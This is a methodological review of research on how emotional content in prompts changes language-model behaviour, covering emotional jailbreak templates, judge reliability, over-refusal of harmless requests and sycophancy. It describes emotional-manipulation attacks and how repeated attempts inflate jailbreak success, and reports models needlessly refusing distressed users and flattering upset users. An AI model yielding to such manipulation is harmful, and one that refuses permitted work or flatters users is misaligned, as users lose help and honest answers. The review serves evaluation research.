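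In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues at IBM (2025) tested seven small open models on AdvBench. One of their four attacks was a single template resembling emotional blackmail, which demanded an answer and claimed that the speaker would come to serious harm without one.

The template had no consistent effect. It significantly lowered attack success in three models, including Llama 2, where the rate fell from 9% to 3%. It significantly raised success in two and made no significant difference in the others. The direction also differed between two versions of one model, Zephyr. The template raised success from 80% to 85% in the version trained only on example conversations, but lowered it from 20% to 9% in the version further trained on preferences between answers.

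Some of these results are fragile. For Vicuna, one of the two models whose rate rose, the paper gives 57% without the template and 91% with it, but elsewhere it reports 57%, not 91%, for what appears to be the same emotional condition. When the team replaced their judge model with Llama Guard, the template seemed to *raise* Llama 2's rate, from 0.5% to 3%.

Even a large and consistent effect would not have shown what emotion does, because the template also contains a demand and a threat. The team wanted to know whether attack success stays stable when the prompt changes, rather than what emotion does, and one template is enough to show that attack success doesn't stay stable.

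They also reviewed 40 papers on the safety of language models to see how other researchers handle such variation. Four (10%) used statistical methods to analyse their results in more depth. Two of those four used them for other purposes, such as measuring agreement between human annotators, so the strict figure is 5%. Readers of the other papers would have little basis for judging whether a difference between two attacks was real or due to chance.

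More templates help only if they don't all share the same confound. If a hundred fear prompts all describe physical danger, researchers still can't tell whether the fear or the danger changed the model's behaviour. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) makes this point against the standard advice to use as many stimuli as possible, and argues that five to ten can be enough if researchers choose them to rule out rival explanations and report the result for each one.

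Simonsohn's first example is a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal someone else's wrongdoing. Across 20 pairs of scenarios, people found it more acceptable on average if the wrongdoing was intentional, but nearly half of the pairs showed no such effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted to get him help rather than see him punished. The average hid this possible confound. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, which Simonsohn wrote with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, describes this as a general problem in psychology: choosing stimuli unsystematically makes confounds likely, and averaging across stimuli makes researchers unlikely to notice them.

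Emotion test suites could adopt both pieces of advice with little extra work. Miao and colleagues already use six families of distressed openings, with eight templates in each, and hold back two templates per family for validation. If suites also published a separate result for every opening, as Kuznetsov and colleagues do for every story, readers could look for the openings responsible for an average.

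### Emotion without emotion words

The most careful attempt to remove confounds from emotional texts comes from research on the internal activity of language models. Researchers in this field look for patterns of activity that correspond to emotions, but a pattern that appears when a model processes "I am furious" may correspond to anger or merely to the word "furious".

Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, offers a set of 480 short texts that avoids this problem. Half of them are emotional and half are not:

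- 192 vignettes convey one of Plutchik's eight emotions at high intensity without naming it;
- 48 more convey the same emotions at moderate intensity;
- 192 neutral vignettes each match one of the high-intensity ones;
- 48 vivid texts, about subjects such as a lathe cutting brass, have no emotional content.

The emotional and neutral vignettes are closely matched. In one vignette meant to convey rage, a man finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4% and he updates a spreadsheet. Both versions have the same characters and many of the same objects, and they are 82 and 81 words long. The pairs therefore control for emotion words, length and topic, and the texts about lathes and ships control for vivid description.

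Each emotion also appears in six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal, caregiving and inheritance, which helps to separate emotion from topic. Keeman had introduced this check in *Whether, Not Which* (2026), with a smaller set of 96 emotional vignettes. If a model represents the topic and not the emotion, its internal response to grief over a death should resemble its response to other emotions about a death more than its response to grief over a career.

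Keeman tested the new vignettes with a program that classifies emotion in text. On average, it gave the high-intensity vignettes a 0.44 probability of being emotional, compared with 0.24 for their neutral partners. But it identified the intended emotion only 5.2% of the time, below the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven options. It was right 82.5% of the time on texts that contained emotion words. It favoured disgust for most of the vignettes without emotion words, whatever their intended emotion.

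Keeman takes this as confirmation that the emotion lies in the situation and not in the vocabulary. The result could also mean that many vignettes are disturbing but don't convey one particular emotion. A brother's theft, for example, could provoke rage, disgust or grief. The classifier may depend too heavily on emotion words to tell these apart, and human readers might do much better. But Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote all the vignettes alone and reports no ratings by other readers.

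The matched pairs have another confound. Keeman made vignettes neutral by removing whatever made the situation emotional, such as threat, loss or betrayal. The rage vignette and its partner therefore differ in whether someone committed a theft, as well as in whether the scene conveys rage. To separate an emotion from the events that cause it, a tester would need a third version in which a bank auditor reports the same theft in a flat tone.

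Keeman designed the texts for studying models' internal activity, but they could also help to show what caused the effect in *FreakOut-LLM*. Many of them describe distress without physical danger, and the stress test has no texts of that kind. Testers could put the vignettes about betrayal and loss in the system prompt, send the same 520 requests, and compare the results with those for the neutral partners. A rise in compliance would show that the effect doesn't depend on physical danger. But until readers have confirmed which emotion each vignette conveys, different results for the "rage" and "terror" vignettes would not be evidence that anger and fear affect the model differently.

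## Does a change in refusals mean a change in safety?

Even if fear in a prompt changes how often a model refuses, the model may be no less safe. It might refuse the same requests in kinder words, or answer more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The judge that scores the replies might also make more mistakes when the replies are emotional.

### Matching phrases and judging content

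A program that searches for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But a model can refuse without using any of the listed phrases, or apologise and then answer.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared phrase matching with human labels on 50 replies to harmful instructions. Phrase matching recognised every reply that complied but only 36% of the refusals, so it would have greatly overstated the attack success rate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports the opposite error on 200 replies, where its phrase patterns found more refusals than three human annotators did. Because the error can go either way, testers can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

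Phrase matching works better on harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound dangerous. Phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of replies, and a trained classifier agreed on 96.3%. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching for counting needless refusals, because a judge model trained to detect unsafe content usually reported fewer of them. This is plausible, since a needless refusal contains nothing unsafe to detect.

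Emotional prompts are harder for phrase matchers to score, because a natural reply to a distressed person often begins with "I'm sorry". A matcher may count that as a refusal even if a full answer follows.

Apologies can mislead judge models too. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) showed 11 judge models pairs of replies that were identical except that one began by apologising and saying it could not respond. The right verdict was a tie, but nine of the judges favoured the apologetic version, by 39 to 97 percentage points. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024, and the added sentence was a refusal rather than sympathy, so the size of the bias may not carry over to emotion tests. But if distress makes a model apologise more often, this bias would make its replies look safer than they are.

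Evaluators that judge content can also disagree. *What Counts as Attack Success?* describes eight automated evaluators that scored the same 1,040 replies to one type of attack. Human labelers marked 48 replies (4.6%) as successes, while the evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The table compares four of the evaluators with the human labels.

| Evaluator | Successes missed | Other replies counted as successes | Resulting attack success rate |
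|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's rate is the closest of the four to the human rate, although it found only 13 of the 48 successes. It wrongly counted about as many other replies as successes as it missed, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. A judge can therefore produce a believable total while missing most of the successes.

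The measured success rate also depends on the threshold for success. One judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, but 1.3% when only the top score counted.

A judge that does well on one set of replies may do poorly on another. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a HarmBench classifier missed fewer than 3% of the harmful replies in a set of 596, whereas the one in the table missed 44%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge's reliability depends on the combination of attack and model.

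### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacker might have, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate is a valid measurement of the probability it estimates.

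They liken failing the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. No sample size would make that comparison fair. They found the same mistake in a well-known comparison of two jailbreak methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method had 392 attempts at each request and succeeded if its best-scoring reply passed the judge, but the second had only one final attempt. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, there is about a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed.

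The team then tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, using a setting that made replies more varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single attempt at the same requests, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

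Many of those 160 requests were also not very harmful. One asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers such requests gets a high "attack success" rate without doing anything unsafe.

Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. In one cited study, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%.

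Using the same judge throughout is still not enough if it makes different errors in different conditions. In the simplest case,

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of true successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose a model's true success rate is 2% after both neutral and fearful prompts, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes in each condition. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of the other replies after neutral prompts and 1.5% after fearful ones, the measured rates will be about 2.3% and 3.3%. That one-point gap is about as large as the stress effect in *FreakOut-LLM*, but here the model hasn't changed at all.

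Testers can meet the first requirement fairly easily when they compare emotion conditions within one suite, because they can use the same requests and the same number of attempts throughout. Comparisons between suites rarely meet it. For example, Failure-First's 22% for emotional manipulation and the 2.61% after stressful stories in *FreakOut-LLM* are based on different requests, judges and definitions of success, so the gap between them doesn't show that manipulation is the stronger attack.

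### Distress and harmless requests

An attack success rate covers only harmful requests, so it can't show whether a model has become less helpful. In *EmoRSS*, Miao and colleagues tested 512 requests from four public collections, half of them harmful and half harmless. They also wrote 48 pairs of short first-person openings, with one opening in each pair expressing distress and the other calm. For example, one described a stomach knotted with anxiety and the other a stomach at ease. The same request followed both openings.

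A human evaluator and GPT-4o rated the openings and then a sample of 64 complete prompt pairs. On a five-point scale, the distressed prompts scored 2.73 points higher for distress than the calm ones. No pair in the sample differed in what the user wanted or in whether the request was harmful. This is a better manipulation check than most emotion tests have, though it relies on only one human evaluator.

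Miao and colleagues used half of the requests to develop a remedy and the other half, 128 harmless and 128 harmful, to measure the effect of distress.

| Model and opening | Harmless requests refused | Published rate | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, calm | 8 of 128 | 5.73% | 0 of 128 |
| Qwen3-8B, distressed | 27 of 128 | 22.92% | 1 of 128 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, calm | 22 of 128 | 18.23% | 0 of 128 |
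| Llama-3.1-8B, distressed | 25 of 128 | 21.35% | 0 of 128 |

The published rates don't match the counts exactly because they give equal weight to three collections of different sizes (32, 32 and 64 requests).

For Qwen3-8B, a suite made only of harmful requests would have recorded one extra harmful reply and missed 19 extra refusals of harmless requests. Chance is a poor explanation for those refusals. Even in the case least favourable to the finding, with 27 requests newly refused and eight no longer refused, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Llama's rise of three requests is too small to distinguish from chance.

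Miao and colleagues didn't test the requests without any opening. The calm openings control for length and first-person style, but they also state that the user is composed. The comparison therefore can't show whether Qwen3-8B refused more because of the distress or less because the calm user sounded reassuring.

The refusal counts for harmless requests also come from phrase matching, while a judge model scored replies to harmful ones. Miao and colleagues define a refusal as a reply with no substantive answer, but their program looked for expressions such as "I'm sorry" near the start of the reply. As they acknowledge, the program counts an apology followed by an answer as a refusal, and can fail to count a reply that only offers comfort.

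They therefore also sorted the replies to the 128 distressed harmless requests by content. Qwen3-8B gave substantive answers to 110 requests and left 18 unanswered, whereas phrase matching had counted 27 as unanswered. Of the 18 replies, ten offered sympathy without addressing the question, and only eight explicitly refused. For Llama-3.1-8B, phrase matching counted too few unanswered requests, 25 compared with 30 by content.

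Miao and colleagues do not report the same sorting for the calm prompts. If phrase matching correctly identified the eight calm refusals, the true increase for Qwen3-8B was about ten requests, roughly half the published effect. Distress may still make the model less helpful, but the published rise in refusals from 5.7% to 22.9% is probably too large.

In another test, Qwen3-8B rewrote the prompts so that the distress was part of the request instead of a separate opening. Phrase matching then found refusals to 5.65% of the harmless requests, almost the same as after a calm opening. But when the replies were judged by content, 38 of the 124 usable requests (31%) had gone unanswered, and 36 of those 38 replies offered only sympathy. A tester relying only on phrase matching would have concluded that distress had no effect. Some of the rewritten messages may have read more like pleas for comfort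 than questions, which would make sympathy a more reasonable response.

### Telling requests apart or refusing more

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates two reasons why refusals might rise. A model might get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might become more likely to refuse both kinds. Similarly, lowering an airport scanner's alarm threshold catches more weapons but also stops more belt buckles, whereas a better scanner catches more weapons without the extra false alarms.

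For refusals, the hit rate H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The two measures are

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ (sensitivity) means the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c (the criterion) means the model is more likely to refuse any request, harmful or harmless.

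Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones after neutral prompts. The table shows two ways fearful prompts could raise its attack success rate from 10% to 20%.

| Condition | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Fear, first possibility | 80% | 4% | 2.59 | 0.45 |
| Fear, second possibility | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

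In the first case, fear has made the model more willing to answer everything, so frightened people get more help with harmless questions. In the second, the model has become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and frightened people get less help. Developers would need to respond differently to the two cases, but they can't tell them apart from the usual score.

The same calculation can't be applied directly to Qwen3-8B, because the model refused all 128 harmful requests after calm openings and z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests, so 128 of 128 becomes 128.5 of 129. The table counts every harmful request that the model didn't fulfil as refused.

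| Qwen3-8B | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 128 | 8 | 4.17 | −0.58 |
| Distressed | 127 | 27 | 3.06 | −0.74 |
| Distressed, without the one harmful reply | 128 | 27 | 3.46 | −0.93 |
| Distressed, harmless requests judged by content | 127 | 18 | 3.33 | −0.60 |

Distress seems to make the model both more inclined to refuse and worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. But these estimates are unstable. Changing the outcome of a single harmful request moves d′ by 0.39 and more than doubles the shift in c. If we judge the harmless requests by content, the shift in c almost disappears.

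The more serious problem is that the hit rate was already too high to rise measurably. If distress had only made the model readier to refuse, it would also have refused slightly more harmful requests. For d′ to stay at 4.17 while refusals of harmless requests rose this much, the model would have had to fulfil only about one harmful request in 2,700. A test with 128 requests can't distinguish that rate from one in 300. Any increase in false alarms will therefore look like a loss of discriminability, even if discriminability hasn't changed. To tell a loss of discriminability from a greater readiness to refuse, testers need harmful requests that the model sometimes fulfils even without the emotion.

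### What moves when the system prompt changes

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used this analysis on a large scale in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote 72 system prompts with eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. They wrote each priority at three levels of clarity, from a vague instruction to explicit rules with a fallback for uncertain cases. They gave ten open-weight models the same 850 requests (600 unsafe and 250 safe) under every system prompt. Because of the cost, they gave three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only 28 to 30 of the requests.

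The priority in the system prompt affected the criterion (c) much more than discriminability (d′). It accounted for 28.6% of the variation in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8.0% for d′. All 13 models refused more readily when the prompt emphasised refusing (average c of 0.30) than when it emphasised answering (0.55). Clearer instructions also made the models refuse more readily, with average c falling from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. d′ differed greatly between models. A stricter system prompt therefore mostly makes a model wrongly answer fewer requests but wrongly refuse more.

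The result may not hold for emotion, because a system prompt gives instructions and a frightened user does not. But testers could analyse an emotion suite in the same way by adding harmless requests and calculating d′ and c for each emotion condition. If fear and anger differed in c but not in d′, ranking them by attack success would only show which emotion makes the model more likely to answer requests in general. If fear also lowered d′ compared with a matched calm text, that would be better evidence of a weakness in the model's safeguards.

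Such an analysis would need a better outcome score than the study's. The judge, a small Llama model, was given only the reply and sorted it into one of six categories. Its label matched a human rater's on 72 of 105 replies. The rater classified 27 replies as "safe help", meaning a limited answer or a safe alternative, but the judge gave only five of them that label and labelled 15 as compliance. The calculation of d′ also counts safe help as a failure to refuse, even when the request was harmful. Gupta and Tanwisuth therefore describe d′ as a measure of refusal behaviour, not of how well a model recognises harm. The distinction would matter more in an emotion suite, because a good reply to a distressed person may combine sympathy, a refusal and an offer of other help.

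### When the reply should change

A model should often reply differently to a desperate person than to a calm one, so not every change caused by emotion is a fault, although all such changes have been counted as faults so far. What should change depends on the request.

| Request | What real distress should change |
|---|---|
| Harmless and unrelated to the distress | The tone, but the model should still answer |
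| Harmful whoever asks | The tone, perhaps with an offer of support, but the model should still refuse |
| Harmless from most people but risky for someone in crisis | Possibly the answer itself |

One of Miao and colleagues' examples fits the first row. Llama-3.1-8B gave a calm user detailed advice on writing a story that resembles a deception, but it refused the same request from a distressed user and suggested seeing a mental health professional. This is a clear failure, because the user's distress gave no reason to withhold writing advice.

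Their example from Qwen3-8B is less clear. When a calm user asked for a story whose main character uses heroin, the model wrote it, but it refused when the user reported powerful anxiety. Miao and colleagues count this as a needless refusal. Most anxious people who ask for such a story presumably just want a story. Still, a clinician might prefer the model to ask how the user is before writing it, and a score that records only "answered" or "refused" has no category for that reply.

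More detailed scoring is possible. Miao and colleagues separate answers that acknowledge the user's distress from sympathetic replies that avoid the question. More than half of Qwen3-8B's answers to distressed users (61 of 110) both acknowledged the distress and answered the request. These answers respond to emotion but are hardly unsafe. *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions* (Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui, 2026) uses categories that run from disengaged replies to the opposite failure, "escalated interpretation", in which the model reads too much into an ambiguous message and offers something close to a diagnosis. A test that counts only refusals would treat such a reply as helpful.

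Testers also need to know how refusals affect the people who receive them. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 people from the two groups. They count a reply that steers the conversation elsewhere as a refusal if it fails to meet the user's reasonable expectations, which is much closer to judging content than to matching phrases. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, the professionals rated refusals at 4.07 on average and the users at 3.64. The survey is too small to show that the groups disagree, and its scenarios came mostly from complaints in the news and online. Still, average ratings near the middle of the scale are a reason not to treat every refusal of a distressed person as a success or as a failure. Participants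 recommended, among other things, refusals that remain supportive and referrals that suit the person's situation.

Making a model ignore emotion altogether causes other problems. Miao and colleagues tried removing the distress by having the model restate each request neutrally before answering it. Qwen3-8B then left nine harmless requests unanswered, down from 18, but it acknowledged the user's distress in only one of 128 replies. Its rate of harmful compliance also rose, from 0.52% to 7.81%. The restatement changed the wording as well as the emotion, so either change could explain the rise. If a test suite scored models only on whether they gave distressed and calm users the same answers, the loss of sympathy would have counted as an improvement.

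## Does sensitivity to emotion carry over from one task to another?

Calling a model "susceptible to fear" suggests a general trait. If the model has one, a frightened user should also change how it behaves on tasks unrelated to refusal, such as answering factual questions or judging the user's opinions. The changes could go in different directions, but the models that change most on one task should tend to change most on others. Results from Qwen3-8B already give some reason to doubt this, since distress made the model refuse more harmless requests but barely affected its compliance with harmful ones.

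This question matters to anyone who sums up a model's sensitivity to emotion in one number, or who uses results on exam questions to predict how the model will behave under attack. A developer who only wants to know about refusals of harmful requests can ignore it.

### Two traits, two methods

Two questionnaires about different traits may correlate only because some people tick "strongly agree" on everything. To detect this, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table.

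Suppose a team measures two traits in 40 models. The first is sensitivity to emotion, meaning how much a model's behaviour changes when the team replaces a calm opening with a matched frightened one. The second is sensitivity to any change of prompt, which the team measures by rewording the calm opening without adding emotion. The team measures both traits on two tasks, counting refusals of harmful requests in one and correct answers to factual questions in the other.

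| | Emotion, refusals | Rewording, refusals | Emotion, facts | Rewording, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, refusals | (0.85) | | | |
| Rewording, refusals | 0.65 | (0.85) | | |
| Emotion, facts | 0.20 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Rewording, facts | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is when the team repeats it. The evidence for a general sensitivity to emotion is the correlation between a model's emotional shift on refusals and its shift on facts, which is weak at 0.20. Campbell and Fiske called this kind of agreement convergent.

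They also expected a trait to correlate better with itself across methods than with a different trait measured by the same method. The emotion scores fail this test badly. A model's emotional shift on refusals correlates at 0.20 with its emotional shift on factual answers, but at 0.65 with its shift on refusals after plain rewording. The matching same-method correlation for factual answers is 0.60. These 40 models differ mainly in how unsteady their refusals are and how unsteady their factual answers are, and fear has little to do with either. The evidence would support a single susceptibility to emotion if the correlation across tasks were 0.60 and the two same-method correlations were about 0.25.

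### Gains of 8% and 115%

Much of the published evidence concerns accuracy, because early research on emotional prompts aimed to improve models' work. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) added one of 11 sentences to ordinary task prompts, a method they named EmotionPrompt. These included a statement that the task mattered to the user's career and encouragement for the model to believe in its abilities. Across six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, they reported relative improvements of 8% on 24 fairly simple tasks and 115% on 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

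Both figures depend on picking the best of the 11 sentences after seeing the results. If the sentences had no effect and their scores varied only by chance, the best of 11 would still be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average.

The 115% is also an average of two very different gains. With task prompts written by people, the best sentences raised the average published BIG-Bench score from 10.16 to 11.92, or 17%, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a human expert. With prompts generated by a program, the score rose from 2.39 to 7.47, or 213%, which is so large mainly because the starting score was so low. Averaged over all 11 sentences, the score with human-written prompts rose by less than half a point, to 10.61.

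*NegativePrompt* (2024) reported that negative sentences could improve performance too, including one about feeling jealous of people who had finished their tasks. If encouragement and jealousy both help, the benefit may come from adding almost any sentence.

*Sticks and Stones*, by Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, reports a much larger test, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Five current frontier models answered questions from four reasoning benchmarks in 28,000 trials, of which 12,000 used positive framing, 12,000 negative framing and 4,000 neutral wording. Each question appeared in all three conditions, and the team fixed its hypotheses in advance. One theory predicted that praise would lower accuracy by making models too eager to please, and another that threats would lower it, as stress can in people.

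Accuracy under positive and negative framing differed by only 0.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.42). Both framings scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below the neutral baseline of 88.9%, but that drop was no longer statistically significant after Joshi and colleagues corrected for testing several hypotheses (p rose from about 0.02 to about 0.06). They then tried a distracting text without emotion, and the results supported distraction as the explanation. They treat this finding as exploratory because they added the control after seeing the main result, but it fits Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that facts about cookies biased answers as much as anxious texts did. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* also reports that neutral prompts were generally the most reliable, while supportive ones made results more variable.

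The experiment is strong evidence that positive and negative tone have the same average effect on current models' reasoning. It is weaker evidence about the original EmotionPrompt result, which came from older models and different tasks. It also doesn't show whether models differ in their sensitivity to tone. If praise raised accuracy by two points in one model and lowered it by two in another, the average effect would be zero, but a trait of individual models could produce exactly this kind of difference.

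### An added sentence or a rewritten question

*Sticks and Stones* uses positive and negative framings, which don't test separate emotions. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Minda Zhao and colleagues tested happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise separately. They placed a sentence of five to eight words expressing one of these emotions before each question, using three models and six benchmarks that covered maths, general reasoning, medicine, reading, common sense and social situations.

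Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. They were larger on SocialIQA, a benchmark about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, but the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. On medical questions, it made little difference whether the user was slightly or "extremely" afraid or angry.

The team also checked whether it mattered who wrote the emotional openings. Four graduate students wrote openings for 250 medical questions, and Qwen3-14B scored about the same with theirs as with GPT-4o's. But only 219 of the questions had a usable answer key, so the test could easily have missed a difference of three or four points.

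Zhao and colleagues tested four models on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, and compared adding an emotional sentence with rewriting the question itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No emotion | Surprised sentence added | Question rewritten, surprise | Question rewritten, other five emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97 | 94.62 | 88.36 | 92.12 to 93.47 |
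| GPT-OSS | 94.67 | 93.07 | 86.96 | 90.75 to 92.19 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00 | 95.06 | 87.18 | 91.67 to 93.32 |
| Qwen3 | 93.93 | 93.74 | 86.66 | 89.84 to 92.65 |

Across all six emotions, an added sentence changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points, whether it came before, within or after the question. Rewriting the question lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points.

A surprised sentence on its own barely changed accuracy in three of the four models and lowered it by 1.6 points in the fourth. A tester who had only the rewritten questions would probably have concluded that all four were vulnerable to surprise. More likely, the surprised rewrites made the problems harder to follow or changed some of them. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the score depended more on the method than on the trait. The published comparison has no rewrite without emotion, so we can't tell from it how much rewriting alone would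 have lowered accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose an emotion for each question. On five benchmarks, it did at least as well as the average fixed emotion. They take this as a sign that emotion has effects that don't show up in averages, and they may be right. But they compared the program with using no emotion and with using fixed emotions, not with a program that chooses among six unemotional sentences, which might have done equally well.

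### Agreeing with upset users

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. Tests of sycophancy seem more likely than maths tests to show effects of emotion, because an emotional message can invite agreement.

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, tested GPT-4o mini with expressions of joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity, at intensities from 1 to 10. Factual accuracy barely changed, and the largest difference was a rise from 91% to 93% with encouragement. The researchers then compared the model's feedback on arguments, maths solutions and poems with and without the emotional text. They scored which version was more positive, with 0.5 meaning no difference. When GPT-4o mini had written the emotional prompts, joy and encouragement scored between 0.52 and 0.73,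 and insecurity between 0.22 and 0.27.

Patel and colleagues conclude that positive emotion increases sycophancy. The results from their human-written prompts don't support this, because three of the six scores for joy and encouragement were below 0.5. As they acknowledge, one model wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, and they ran no significance tests. The measure is also doubtful, since a cheerful reply can still point out every mistake in a poem or a proof. Their main results average over the intensity levels, so they don't show whether stronger emotion had a larger effect.

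Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, did more to separate emotion from a request for agreement. They gave nine open-weight models the same situations in eight versions. The user was confident or upset in some versions, and asked for reassurance or an independent judgement in others. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of agreeable verdicts from the neutral version, on a subset of the items.

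| What the user added | Accepting an unsupported statement | Siding with a user whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A request for reassurance | +22.4 | +15.3 |
| Being upset and overwhelmed | −0.8 | +5.2 |
| A request for independent judgement | −19.6 | −4.2 |

Two alternative wordings of each addition gave similar averages. Huang and colleagues write that emotional pressure often increases sycophancy, but these figures show an increase only for the moral verdicts, where asking for reassurance had about three times the effect. The neutral version had no extra sentence about the user, so some of the 5.2 points may come from adding one. Upset people often ask for reassurance, but a test that combined distress and that request in one plea would overstate the effect of distress, because most of the effect would come from the request.

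The same team scored how much each model's verdicts varied across all eight versions by calculating the share of pairs of versions with different verdicts. A model that sides with the user in two of the eight versions scores 12/28, or 0.43. The measure is close to the second trait in the invented matrix, sensitivity to any change of prompt. It doesn't measure how agreeable a model is, since several models sided with the user so consistently on open-ended requests for advice that their scores were low.

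Steering a model's internal activations can also change how much it agrees with users, but that alters the model instead of the message it receives.

### Do warmer models make more mistakes?

A model's sensitivity to emotion might depend on how developers train it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on 1,617 real conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's replies. They had told GPT-4o to make the replies sound warmer but keep the content the same. They then asked the original and warm models questions about facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

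On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap. This suggests that training can make a model's factual answers more sensitive to sadness in particular.

The warm and original models refused harmful requests from AdvBench at similar rates. The comparison used plain requests, so it shows only that warmth training left ordinary refusals intact. It doesn't test whether sensitivity to emotion carries over from facts to refusals, such as whether a sad user would get more harmful answers from a warm model than from the original. Putting the same sad sentences before the harmful requests would have tested this and filled one of the missing cells in the matrix.

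In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues published *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, a reply to an earlier preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They argue that the models became less reliable because the training conversations were so unlike the short factual questions in the tests. They rebuilt the training set at nearly ten times the size and trained three small models on it, once with warm replies and once with the original replies.

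Their evidence for this is good. Three of the question sets had also appeared in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues. On these, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, so warmth did not add to the loss.

Ibrahim and colleagues' own control suggests otherwise. They trained three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models did about as well as the originals or better. If the conversations themselves had caused the harm, cold training should have been harmful too. Differences in the amount of training or the size of the models may explain the disagreement. The quality of the replies could also matter, because Shi and colleagues' control used ChatGPT's original replies, whereas the warm and cold versions were rewrites that may have been better or worse answers.

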